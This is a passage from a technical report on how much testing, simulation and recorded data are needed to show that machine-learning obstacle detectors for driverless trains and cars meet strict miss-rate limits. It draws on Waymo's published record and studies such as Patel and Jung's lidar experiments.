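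Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by a different route. They used Bayesian statistics, which treats the failure rate as an uncertain quantity. The analyst describes what is known about the rate before the test with a probability distribution, the prior, and the test results turn it into another distribution, the posterior. For an analyst who starts with no useful knowledge, they found that after T hours without a failure,

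probability of surviving another t hours = T ÷ (T + t)

When t equals T, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for ten years without a failure has an even chance of running another ten without one. For a 95% chance of one more failure-free year, it must already have run for 19 years without a failure. An analyst who wants an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours must first observe a billion.

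They also considered other grounds for confidence. A good record with similar projects helps less than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is 11 in 12. Debugging brings diminishing returns because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. In one command-and-control system, the mean time to failure grew only 3.6-fold while accumulated test time grew 12-fold.

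The practical advice is therefore to avoid needing such extreme reliability from any one piece of software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear plants under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check that figure with about 30,000 demands, and separate safety systems have to provide the rest of the protection.

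According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Beating human drivers

Self-driving cars are usually compared with human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock found that self-driving cars would have to travel hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their safety, depending on the claim. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence on deaths and injuries.

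Kalra and Paddock's best-known figure comes from the zero-failure rule, with miles in place of hours. They used the 2013 US death rate for human driving, which *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives as 1.09 per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles, all of which must be driven without a death.

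This test suits only cars that are much safer than human drivers. A car that is 20% safer would have a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so it would usually fail the test despite being safer.

Showing that a car causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers takes 4.97 billion test miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer car about 43. Random variation gives a count of 43 a standard deviation of 6.6, so the gap of 11 is just large enough to rule out chance at 95% confidence. A car that really was 20% safer would still fail the test about half the time, because chance would push its count above 43. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need 24 years to cover the distance.

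Showing that a failure rate is below a limit takes more testing the closer the true rate is to that limit. To show that its cars are safer than human drivers, a manufacturer therefore needs far more evidence if they are slightly safer than if they are ten times safer.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

In 2016, Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions, according to Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self Driving Cars*. Waymo (2026), an American driverless taxi company, now drives that far in about two and a half weeks. Its published safety record, through June 2026, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At more than 4 million miles a week, the total has probably passed 350 million since then.

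Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The approximate counts follow from its published rates and differences:

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
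| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |

This is strong evidence on injuries. With three serious crashes, the multiplier is 7.8, so the record supports a serious-crash rate below 0.029 per million miles, about one-seventh of the human rate.

The human figure for injuries includes a correction for crashes not reported to the police, which Waymo estimates at 32%. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything understates its advantage. But it also leaves out possible serious crashes for which it could not obtain a police report in time, which could overstate the advantage.

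The record is much weaker on deaths, even though 271 million miles is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Their figure requires that no deaths occur, and Waymo's summary does not separate deaths from serious injuries. No deaths in 271.3 million miles would support a claim that the rate is below 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the 2013 human rate. One death would raise that bound to 1.75, and two to 2.32. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

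The comparison is with the average across all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. The UN's "competent and careful" driver is a harder standard. Waymo says it cannot easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

The record is also a limited measure of obstacle detection because it counts only crashes, and most missed obstacles may not lead to one. Suppose all seven crashes with injured pedestrians came from misses, and one miss in ten injures somebody. The detector then misses about 2.6 in ten million relevant pedestrians if the cars meet one per mile, or 2.6 in 100,000 if they meet one per 100 miles. Waymo has not published enough to tell which rate is closer. Remote staff can also help a car interpret a difficult scene, so the record reflects the combined performance of the cars and the staff.

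The miles also come from many versions of the software and hardware. Waymo pools them because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes in each group, and it relies on a separate safety review before each release. In July 2026, Waymo began driving a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist on board. The 271 million miles are a reason to expect this vehicle to be safe, but they don't measure its crash rate. They also don't cover driving in snow, since none of the five areas gets much of it.

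### Starting from earlier evidence

The zero-failure rule leaves out everything that engineers knew before the test. A manufacturer may have reviewed the design, simulated millions of encounters and added a simple backup brake. Bayesian statistics can take that evidence into account.

Choosing the prior is difficult. An engineer might honestly say "I am 90% sure that we met our design goal" but have no basis for specifying a probability distribution over all possible failure rates. The shape of that distribution strongly affects the result when a test produces few or no failures. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only the statement that the engineer can defend and uses the least favourable prior consistent with it.

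Suppose the freight train's limit is 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the designers aimed for 10⁻⁹, and an assessor is 90% sure that they succeeded. If the test produces no failures, the calculation has three steps.

1. Find the least favourable prior. It puts the 90% exactly at 10⁻⁹, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 10% just above 10⁻⁷, where the train breaks its limit but does so as rarely as possible, so that a test is least likely to expose it.
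2. Calculate how likely a clean record is in each case. After 7.5 million hours, a train at 10⁻⁹ has a 99% chance of no failures, and a train at 10⁻⁷ has a 47% chance.
3. Combine the two. The good case has a weight of 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.893 and the bad case 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.047. The probability that the train meets its limit is 0.893 ÷ (0.893 + 0.047), or 95%.

The assessor needs 7.5 million hours instead of 30 million. With θ for the prior belief, ε for the design goal and p for the limit, the general formula for a 95% posterior probability and no failures is

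T = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

| Prior belief that the train meets 10⁻⁹ | Failure-free hours needed | Years, 100 trains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52 million | 59 |
| 50% | 30 million | 34 |
| 80% | 16 million | 18 |
| 90% | 7.5 million | 8.6 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

An assessor who gives the designers an even chance of success saves no testing compared with the zero-failure rule. Zhao and colleagues' example, for road deaths, shows the same pattern. Under the zero-failure rule, a car needs 275 million miles to support a claim that its death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. It needs 69 million if the assessor is 90% sure that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers, but 476 million if the assessor is only 10% sure.

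The last row of the table shows the main objection to the method. An assessor who is 95% sure at the start needs no testing, because the prior already contains the conclusion. Raising that initial belief from 90% to 95% removes the need for 7.5 million hours of testing, yet it is hard to imagine what evidence could justify choosing one figure over the other for a detector with millions of weights. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that someone who can test for only 1,000 hours, and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, must essentially believe this before testing starts.

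Zhao and colleagues accept that no one yet knows how to justify a strong enough prior for automated cars. The best source they suggest is a safety subsystem that does not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify it by conventional means. This would support a safety claim for a detector only if the subsystem could prevent the collision without relying on the detector to detect the obstacle.

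With this method, no amount of failure-free testing can support a limit stricter than the design goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it. A single failure also greatly increases the testing needed. To claim fewer than 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, an assessor with 90% prior belief that the car meets its goal needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under the ordinary rule for one failure. This is because the least favourable prior after a failure is one in which a car that met its goal would be almost perfect, so a death strongly suggests that the car did not meet it.

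The required mileage depends on how close to perfect the assessor thinks the vehicle could be, expressed as the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues chose 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. With 10⁻¹² instead, their formula gives about 2.2 billion miles. Nobody can measure this rate, but choosing a different value changes the required mileage by a factor of almost two.

The approach is more practical for modest claims. For example, an inspection robot might be allowed one failure per 1,000 miles and be designed for one per 10,000. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the robot meets its design goal needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 under the zero-failure rule.

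### Checking the assumptions

These calculations assume that test conditions match those in service. Suppose a train spends 10% of its service hours in snow and the test includes none. Thirty million failure-free hours then bound the failure rate in other weather, but the rate in snow remains unknown. To keep the overall rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the rate in snow has to be below 10⁻⁶ even if the train never fails in other weather. Showing that takes three million failure-free hours in snow.

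The rule still holds if the failure rate varies from hour to hour. If the rate is higher at night and the test includes the right share of night hours, the expected number of failures depends only on the average rate. Changes over the system's life are harder to cover. A hundred new trains can gather 877,000 hours in a year, but none of those hours involves a ten-year-old camera with a scratched lens. Butler and Finelli point out that if the rate changes with time, testers have to estimate it separately for each period, which takes even more testing.

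Test runs may also not be independent. In the Dutch trial, ten mannequin runs would support a miss rate below 26% if each run were drawn independently from all the encounters the train might have. But the runs shared the same kind of track, similar light and probably the same mannequin. Suppose a detector always misses people in one in ten combinations of clothing and background and never misses them in the others. It has a 90% chance of passing all ten runs if they use the same combination, but a 35% chance if each run's combination is chosen independently. The same problem arises when many vehicles drive the same route on the same day, or when testers count the frames of one recording as separate tests.

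Testers also have to notice the failures. If the detector misses a person who steps aside before the train passes, the log may contain no sign of the miss. When reviewers find only half of the misses, the required hours double, because the test measures only half of the true rate. If the operator learns only of misses that end in a collision, and one in ten does, the freight train needs 300 million hours instead of 30 million. An independent record of what was on the track, for example from a second set of sensors and human reviewers, can therefore save more time than adding trains.

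Manufacturers are most certain to break the assumption that the software stays unchanged. Developers retrain detectors when they find errors, and each new version may fail where the old one did not. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a bad fix can raise the failure rate by any amount, and that the only direct way to rule this out is to run the new version for a long time. Models of how reliability improves cannot replace that test. Zhao and colleagues fitted several of them to 528 occasions when Waymo's test cars handed control to a human driver, and estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next one. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for approving a safety-critical system, because the effect of a harmful update would not show up in the forecast until the next failure.

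On a strict reading, the count of test hours restarts from zero after every update, unless the manufacturer can justify carrying over some of the old evidence. A fleet of 100 trains that receives new software every month gathers about 73,000 hours on each version. If no train misses an obstacle in that time, the operator can claim only that the rate is below 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, a bound about 400 times the limit.

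## Counting recorded data as evidence

Recorded drives avoid part of this problem, because a manufacturer can replay the same recordings through every new version of the detector in a few days. They also contain many frames, since a camera that takes ten a second produces a million in 28 hours. If each frame were a separate test, a million of them without a miss would support a claim that the miss rate is below three in a million, not far from the freight train's limit of 1.2 per million demands.

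Frames from one recording are not separate tests, because if something causes the detector to miss an object, it will keep missing it for as long as that cause lasts. If a train takes 30 seconds to approach a worker in a dark coat, the recording holds 300 frames of the same person in the same coat and light. The frames after the first few add little information about how the detector would handle someone else on another day.

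How much they add depends on the correlation ρ between frames of the same recording. It is 0 if misses are independent and 1 if the detector misses an obstacle either in every frame or in none. With N frames in total and m frames per recording, an estimate of the average miss rate is about as precise as one from

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent frames. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested a lidar detector on 6,019 labelled frames from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. The frames came from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds, so there were about 40 per scene. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 1,200 independent frames, and if it is 0.5, about 290. Verifiers rarely know ρ, so anyone who wants a guaranteed bound has to count something larger than a frame.

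### Choosing the independent unit

The unit is what the verifier treats as one independent sample of the conditions in service. To choose it, the verifier can consider what might make the detector fail on a whole group of frames at once. A pedestrian's dark coat can cause this throughout one encounter, so all frames of that person belong in one unit. Low sun or a dirty lens can cause it for a whole morning, so all of that morning's encounters may have to count as one unit. Larger units are more likely to be independent, but the same data contain fewer of them.

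The zero-failure rule works for units as it does for hours. With a limit α on the share of failed units and an accepted error probability δ, the number of independent units that the detector must handle without a failure is

n = ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α)

| Limit on failures | Units needed if δ = 5% | Units needed if δ = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 36,887 |

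These are minimums, and a single failure raises them. The last column applies to tests that can wrongly accept or wrongly reject a detector and therefore split the 5% evenly between those two errors.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Engineers use recorded data both to choose a detector's threshold and to test the detector. If they try 100 thresholds on the same data and keep the one with the best result, that result may be due to luck. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) describe a procedure that accounts for this. It works with any trained network and only requires the engineer to fix a limit α, an error probability δ and a list of candidate thresholds in advance.

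For each candidate, the engineer supposes that the true error rate is above the limit and calculates a p-value, which bounds the probability of getting data this good if that were so. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the simplest formula, in which r is the error rate measured on n units and lies below α:

p = e^(−2n(α − r)²)

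With 1,000 units and a limit of 10%, a measured rate of 5% gives a p-value of 0.007, so the candidate passes at δ = 0.05. A measured rate of 7% gives a p-value of 0.17, so the candidate fails. At strict limits this formula needs more data than necessary, about 15,000 units without an error to support a limit of 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a sharper p-value, which equals (1 − α)ⁿ when there are no errors. That is the chance that a detector exactly at the limit handles all n units correctly. This is the same as the zero-failure rule, so 299 units without an error are enough to support the 1% limit.

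Testing a hundred candidates still gives a hundred chances of a fluke. One remedy is to require a p-value below δ ÷ 100 from each, but this raises the minimum from 299 units to 757. The procedure can keep the minimum at 299 by testing the candidates in a fixed order, starting with the one most likely to meet the limit, and stopping at the first failure. The engineer can then end up with an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable one in the list passes, which happens with probability at most δ. For missed obstacles, the natural order starts at the lowest score threshold and moves up.

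Learn then Test grew out of conformal prediction, a family of methods that can, for example, enlarge a detector's boxes until at least 90% of them contain the whole object. Both kinds of guarantee assume independent units and hold on average over data like the calibration data. If 5% of the frames show snow, the boxes could be wrong in every snowy frame and the 90% guarantee would still hold.

### A lidar detector in rain and at long range

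Patel and Jung tested what happens to such a threshold when the conditions change. Their detector was an ensemble of four PointPillars networks, a common design for lidar, trained from different random starting values. It reported a car only where at least three of the networks placed a box. They measured uncertainty in two ways, by how much the boxes differed in position and size and by how low the networks' average confidence was. The system discarded every detection whose uncertainty exceeded the threshold.

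The limit applied to wrong detections, meaning boxes that matched no labelled car. Patel and Jung calculated the share of accepted boxes in each frame that were wrong, then averaged it over all frames. This measure covers false alarms and badly placed boxes but not missed obstacles. The target limits were 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Patel and Jung also tried 5% and 10%, but only to find where the test would start to produce results.

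They selected thresholds with Learn then Test under one condition and used them unchanged under another: from near to far cars, from clear weather to rain, from nuScenes to the KITTI driving images, and the reverse of each. The change of dataset served as a control, because each dataset had its own separately trained ensemble. For every transfer they calculated a confidence interval for the share of wrong detections in the new condition. The data showed that the detector met the limit if the whole interval lay below it, and that it broke the limit if the whole interval lay above. Otherwise the result was undetermined. They repeated everything with five random divisions of the data into parts for selecting and testing, which gave 240 outcomes:

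| | Counted in frames | Counted in sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that settled the question | 168 of 240 | 5 of 240 |
| Limits shown to be met | 1%, 5% and 10%, for some transfers | 10% only, on nuScenes |
| Limits shown to be broken | 1%, 5% and 10%, for some transfers | None |

The results look informative when counted in frames. The threshold for box disagreement broke the 1% limit in all five divisions when applied to KITTI instead of nuScenes. It also broke that limit in some divisions when the distance changed, but in rain it broke only the looser limits. At the 10% limit, at least one of the two uncertainty measures failed in four or more divisions after a move to far cars or to rain.

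The usual separation score, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1, would not have revealed the rise in accepted errors in rain. Confidence-based uncertainty separated correct detections from wrong ones with a score of 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain. But wrong detections were more common in rain, at 42% of all detections instead of 33%, and they were spread differently over the frames. With a threshold selected for the 10% limit, the average share of wrong detections among accepted boxes rose from 9% to 17%. The rain scenes also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the cause.

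Where a transferred threshold did meet the 1% limit, it kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A frame with no accepted boxes counts as free of errors, so a detector that reports nothing would meet any such limit. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target on missed objects, tested in the same way.

Neither dataset held enough independent sequences to show that any target limit was met, and no transfer was shown to exceed one. At the 1% limit, selecting a threshold takes at least 299 independent sequences and testing it takes 368. The nuScenes scenes provided 68 sequences for selecting and 67 for testing, and KITTI's 45 drives provided about 20 for each. Only 9 to 12 rain scenes fell into each part, too few even for the 10% limit.

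Patel and Jung consider the sequence the right unit unless someone shows that the frames are independent. This seems the safer default, though a whole scene could be too large a unit, since counting by sequence ignores everything that varies within it. Even a count of 150 may be too high, because nuScenes cut several scenes from the same continuous drive. A manufacturer could record 368 scenes of 20 seconds in about two hours, but it lacks 368 separate occasions of rain.

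The study's error rates are weak evidence of how a commercial product would perform, because the study covered only one network design and one class of object, and the nuScenes networks had only about half of their usual training. After the vote, the detections matched 40% of the labelled cars on nuScenes, compared with 86% on KITTI.

### Kinds of obstacle that nobody has recorded

A collection can hold thousands of independent encounters and still lack a kind of obstacle that the detector always misses, such as a tarpaulin on the line. Working out how many encounters would reveal every kind is known as the coupon collector's problem, after people who collect picture cards until they have the full set. With 100 equally likely kinds, the first draw always brings a new one, but once 99 have appeared, the last takes another 100 draws on average. The full set takes

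100/100 + 100/99 + … + 100/1 ≈ 519

draws on average, and about 750 for a 95% chance of completing it. Real obstacles are not equally likely, and the rarest kind then determines the total. A kind that makes up one encounter in 100,000 needs about 300,000 draws to have a 95% chance of appearing even once.

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) proposed a rule for when to stop collecting driving data. Engineers sort the recorded situations into types, such as lane changes and emergency braking, and count each type. They add a hypothetical unseen type with an assumed frequency, then repeatedly simulate random draws until every type has appeared, and find the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the simulations. If the real collection is larger than that number and contains no unlisted type, they treat the list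 as complete down to the assumed frequency.

Hauer and colleagues tried this on four distributions, three of them invented, with 6 to 45 types each. A hypothetical type with a frequency of one in 100,000 required between 299,000 and 334,000 samples, and the number of known types hardly mattered. The direct calculation gives 300,000 in all four cases. A frequency of 0.9 in 100,000 would produce the higher results, so rounding in the simulation may explain them. When the hypothetical type is much rarer than the known ones, an engineer can skip the simulation and use the zero-failure rule.

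For the freight train, with two demands a day, 300,000 encounters would take 411 years with one train or about four years with 100. Even 300,000 encounters are not enough, because if the detector always misses a kind with a frequency of one in 100,000, this kind alone causes ten misses per million demands, eight times the limit. Ruling out a single always-missed kind whose frequency equals the limit takes 2.5 million encounters, as many as testing the detector directly. But looking for kinds doesn't require an automated train. The cameras can be carried on ordinary trains with drivers, and a railway has many more of these trains.

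A list of kinds of encounter can look complete when it isn't, for two reasons. Hauer and colleagues point out that more driving in flat country will not reveal the situations that occur in mountains. There can also be many kinds that are each too rare to notice but together are common. A thousand kinds that each occur once in a million encounters make up one encounter in a thousand. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to estimate the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind, which is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of encounters. If 20 kinds have appeared once each in 10,000 encounters, about one future encounter in 500 will be of a kind not yet on the list.

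### Can the network's own classes replace real kinds?

The result also depends on how finely people divide the kinds, because a finer division makes each kind rarer. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a person with an umbrella is a separate kind. Gleirscher and colleagues propose deriving the kinds from the network. They count two images as the same kind if one can change gradually into the other without ever changing the network's output. The tester samples images of obstacles until every kind has appeared, then adds a hypothetical unseen kind, as Hauer and colleagues do.

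A network may group images differently from a person. For example, it might respond to a man in grey much as it does to a signal post. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, regard this as the crucial problem with ordinary statistical testing. So a tester who picks obstacles that look varied to a person cannot show that they are independent samples for the network.

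For a network with a miss rate of about 4%, an ordinary test needs 367,702 independent images to put the upper bound no more than 0.1 percentage points above the measured rate, at 99.9% confidence. A camera recording ten frames a second takes that many images in about ten hours, but they are not independent, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene.

For the test based on classes, they invented an example because no public set of real railway obstacles existed. They assumed ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which makes 55 combinations. Each combination had three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, giving 330 classes, each with a frequency of about 0.00012. Covering all of them took 52,617 images on average. To be safe, they planned five batches of 90,000 images, or 450,000 in total. They concluded that a class that never appeared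 in these images would have a frequency of at most about one in 100,000. They consider this negligible because their design tolerates a miss rate of several per cent in each channel and relies on redundancy to compensate.

The method therefore needs more images than the ordinary test, but it checks that the test has triggered each network response the analysis identified. It still cannot replace a list of real obstacles, because the network outputs "no obstacle" both for an empty track and for a tarpaulin that it misses. The two images can fall into the same class, and only a human label distinguishes them. If the database contains no tarpaulins, a tester can cover every class without finding out that the detector misses them.

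The class frequencies also come from the database, not from the railway line. Peleska and colleagues expect testers to add many altered copies of existing images to their image sets, but these copies are not independent samples. The number of classes in a full-sized detector is also unknown, and retraining changes the classes.

### Keeping test data separate

Dividing frames at random between training and testing is an easy way to spoil a test. Labelled nuScenes frames are half a second apart, so a random split puts nearly identical pictures on both sides. ISO/PAS 8800 lists this practice as a lack of independence.

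As a check, Patel and Jung tested thresholds under the same condition for which they had selected them. When they divided the nuScenes frames at random, none of 112 outcomes broke the limit. When they kept each recording whole, 5 of 113 did. Both results are within the 7.5% that the theory allows, but the random division probably made the thresholds look better than they were. Testers should keep recordings whole when they divide the data, and preferably whole days and places too.

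Reusing a test set also weakens the evidence it provides. Suppose a manufacturer replays the same recordings through 20 successive versions of a detector, each with a true miss rate exactly at the limit. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so if the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing the error probability by 20 restores the guarantee and raises the minimum for a 1% limit from 299 units to 597. Such corrections don't help if the developers study the misses and train the next version on similar images. The test set has then become training data, and the tester needs a new test set.

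### Sampling by condition

Suppose 60% of the train's encounters happen in clear weather, 30% in rain and 10% in snow. The operator can afford 3,000 independent encounters, and the detector misses none of them. The operator could record them in the same proportions as in service or record equal numbers in each condition:

| Encounters in clear weather, rain and snow | Bound on overall miss rate | Bound in snow |
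|---|---|---|
| 1,800, 900 and 300 | 0.10% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 in each | 0.41% | 0.41% |

The bounds for the three individual conditions split the 5% error probability among them, so all three hold at once with at least 95% confidence. The overall rate weights each condition by its share of encounters in service.

Proportional sampling gives the stricter overall bound, but only for this mix of weather. If the train moves to a line where 30% of encounters happen in snow, the 0.10% bound no longer applies. The bound from equal sampling holds for every mix, because no weighted average can exceed the worst condition. Patel and Jung note that the data within each condition must resemble those in service, which may not hold when labels are coarse. For example, a nuScenes scene counts as rain if its description contains the word "rain", so the label does not separate a downpour from a wet road.

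*CUBICS* (2026) applies the same idea with Bayesian statistics. It estimates the failure probability separately for each situation, combines the estimates weighted by how often each situation occurs, and updates them with operational evidence even when it is uncertain which situation applied. In a study of a YOLO detector on BDD100K driving images, the method revealed weaknesses in particular situations and gaps in the data that a single overall rate did not show.

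### Errors in the labels

A test compares the detector's output with labels that people have drawn, and when the limit on misses is strict, labelling mistakes can outnumber the detector's own. If one label in 10,000 marks a person who isn't there, even a perfect detector appears to miss 100 people per million labels, more than 80 times the freight train's limit. Reviewers can find these false labels by checking every apparent miss.

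That review corrects only the errors that make the detector look worse. If the annotator and the detector both overlook a person in dark clothes, nobody checks the frame, because the label and the detector's output match. A second annotator, working independently on a random sample, gives some idea of how often this happens. Suppose the first annotator finds 950 people, the second finds 940, and 900 of these are the same. The standard estimate of the true number is 950 × 940 ÷ 900, or about 992. Together the two found 990, so about two people remain unlabelled. The real number is probably higher, because both annotators are likely to miss someone who is hard to see.

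Missing labels distort false-alarm counts too. On KITTI, Patel and Jung excluded 2,454 detections that lay on vans or in parts of the image the annotators had deliberately left unlabelled. One of their analyses counted another 1,536 detections as wrong. These overlapped labelled cars only slightly or not at all, and overlapped no other labelled object. Some may have been real cars that the annotators had missed, but nobody has checked how many.

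### Misses that never enter the data

The most serious gap arises when which recordings are kept depends partly on the detector's output. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 obstacles and the detector misses 50 of them. To save storage, the vehicles keep a clip only if the detector reports something or the driver brakes hard, and drivers brake hard in ten of the 50 missed cases. The test set then holds 960 encounters with ten misses, so the measured miss rate is about 1%, while the true rate is 5%. Collecting data from more vehicles in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

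Labelling can introduce the same error. Many annotators start from boxes a detector proposed, and it is easier to correct a badly placed box than to notice a missing one.

Sorting encounters by a condition such as distance can also hide missed detections. Patel and Jung defined near and far by where the detector placed its box, which makes sense for wrong detections, since there may be no real car to measure. But a missed car has no box, so a tester who sorted encounters this way would drop every miss from both groups. To measure misses, the tester has to take the distance from the labels or from another sensor.

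The recording rule should therefore not depend on the detector's output. An operator can save clips at random times, place cameras at level crossings, or record everything on a few trains. Annotators can then label at least part of the footage without seeing the detector's boxes. This takes a lot of work for the freight train, because at two demands a day someone has to search about 12 hours of video to find each one.

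## Using simulation to shorten the campaign

With a simulator, the tester doesn't have to search through 12 hours of video, because the simulator can stage an encounter every few seconds and the tester already knows what is on the track. It can also stage dangerous encounters far more often than they occur in service. The raw results then exaggerate the danger, so the tester has to weight them to match how often each type of encounter occurs in service.

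### Describing encounters by parameters

The tester first describes a type of encounter, called a scenario, by its parameters. For a person on the track, these might be the train's speed, the distance at which the person comes into view, their clothing, the height of the sun and the amount of rain. Each test sets every parameter to one value. The tester then estimates how often each combination of values occurs in service, called its exposure.

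In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 36 test cases in which another car cuts in front of an automated car. They used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to estimate how often each combination of distance and relative speed occurs, graded the combinations by how hard the automated car would have to brake, and took more test cases from the high-risk grades.

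Multiplying the frequencies of separate parameters can give the wrong exposure. Suppose the sun is low in 5% of encounters and 2% of encounters involve schoolchildren. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.1% of encounters. But if half of the encounters with schoolchildren happen on the way to school at sunrise, the true figure is 1%.

The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles also use scenarios. Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues note in *Tests and Audit Requirements* that none of the performance requirements in these rules mentions a possible AI component. An applicant must therefore work out which parameters matter to a detector, such as the contrast between a coat and the background.

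### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability of encounter x in service, and let M(x) be 1 if the detector misses the obstacle and 0 if it reports it. The miss rate per demand is

R = Σ P(x) × M(x)

The tester can choose a different distribution, q(x), that contains more dangerous encounters. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

R = Σ q(x) × [P(x) ÷ q(x)] × M(x)

This is the average of P(x) ÷ q(x) × M(x) over encounters drawn from q. The tester can therefore estimate it by running n encounters from q, giving each miss the weight P(x) ÷ q(x), adding up the weights and dividing by n.

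Suppose one encounter in a million involves a person lying between the rails in low sun. The tester includes this situation in one run in ten, so 10,000 runs contain about 1,000 of them. Each of these runs has a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.1, or 0.00001. If the detector misses 300 of these people and nothing else, the estimate is 300 × 0.00001 ÷ 10,000, or 0.3 misses per million encounters. Sampling at the natural frequency would take about a billion runs to reach the same precision.

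Even with no misses, the other 9,000 runs support only the claim that the miss rate in ordinary encounters is below 3 ÷ 9,000, which is nearly 280 times the freight train's limit of 1.2 per million. The method has measured one known danger very efficiently but provides little evidence about other dangers.

An error in the exposure estimate changes the estimated miss rate by the same factor. If the situation occurs once in 100,000 encounters instead of once in a million, the true miss rate is 3 per million, which exceeds the limit. Running more simulations cannot reveal this error, because the exposure estimate comes from outside the simulator. An operator who has seen the situation once in a million recorded encounters can say only, with 95% confidence, that its frequency is between 0.025 and 5.6 per million. At the upper end, the miss rate would be 1.7 per million.

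The estimate is also wrong if q leaves out a kind of failure. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that q must cover every encounter in which the system can fail. Suppose the detector also misses every tarpaulin, and tarpaulins make up two encounters in a million. The true miss rate is then 2.3 per million, but a simulator without tarpaulins still gives 0.3.

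Including a few tarpaulins may not help. If one run in 100,000 contains a tarpaulin, a campaign of 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing none, and the estimate stays at 0.3. If one does appear, its weight of 0.2 adds 20 per million to the estimate. The method is right on average, but any single campaign gives an estimate that is far too low or far too high. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) also warns that importance sampling can fail when q covers the failures poorly.

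### A thousandfold speed-up for driving decisions

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often an automated car crashes in traffic. Their basic test simulated 400 m of driving on a two-lane motorway. Ten times a second, models based on recorded driving gave a probability for each manoeuvre another vehicle could make. A neural network chose when the most critical nearby vehicle should make a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in, so that these manoeuvres happened more often than in real traffic.

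The other vehicles continued to drive naturally, which limited how much the weights varied. A test's weight is the product of P ÷ q over all its time steps. If every vehicle behaved unnaturally at every step, this product would vary so much between tests that a few would dominate the estimate.

The network was difficult to train because crashes are rare and most moments of driving do not affect them. Feng and colleagues removed these moments, more than 99% of all time steps, and trained the network on the rest.

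In natural simulated traffic, the car crashed in 1.58 of every ten million tests. Estimating such a rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence, takes about 30 crashes, or 190 million tests. In the altered traffic, the car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 tests, and each crash counted as about 1/20,000 of a crash on average. The same precision took about 91,000 tests, roughly 2,100 times fewer. In other motorway set-ups, the reduction was between 940 and 2,300 times. These figures exclude the simulation needed to train the network.

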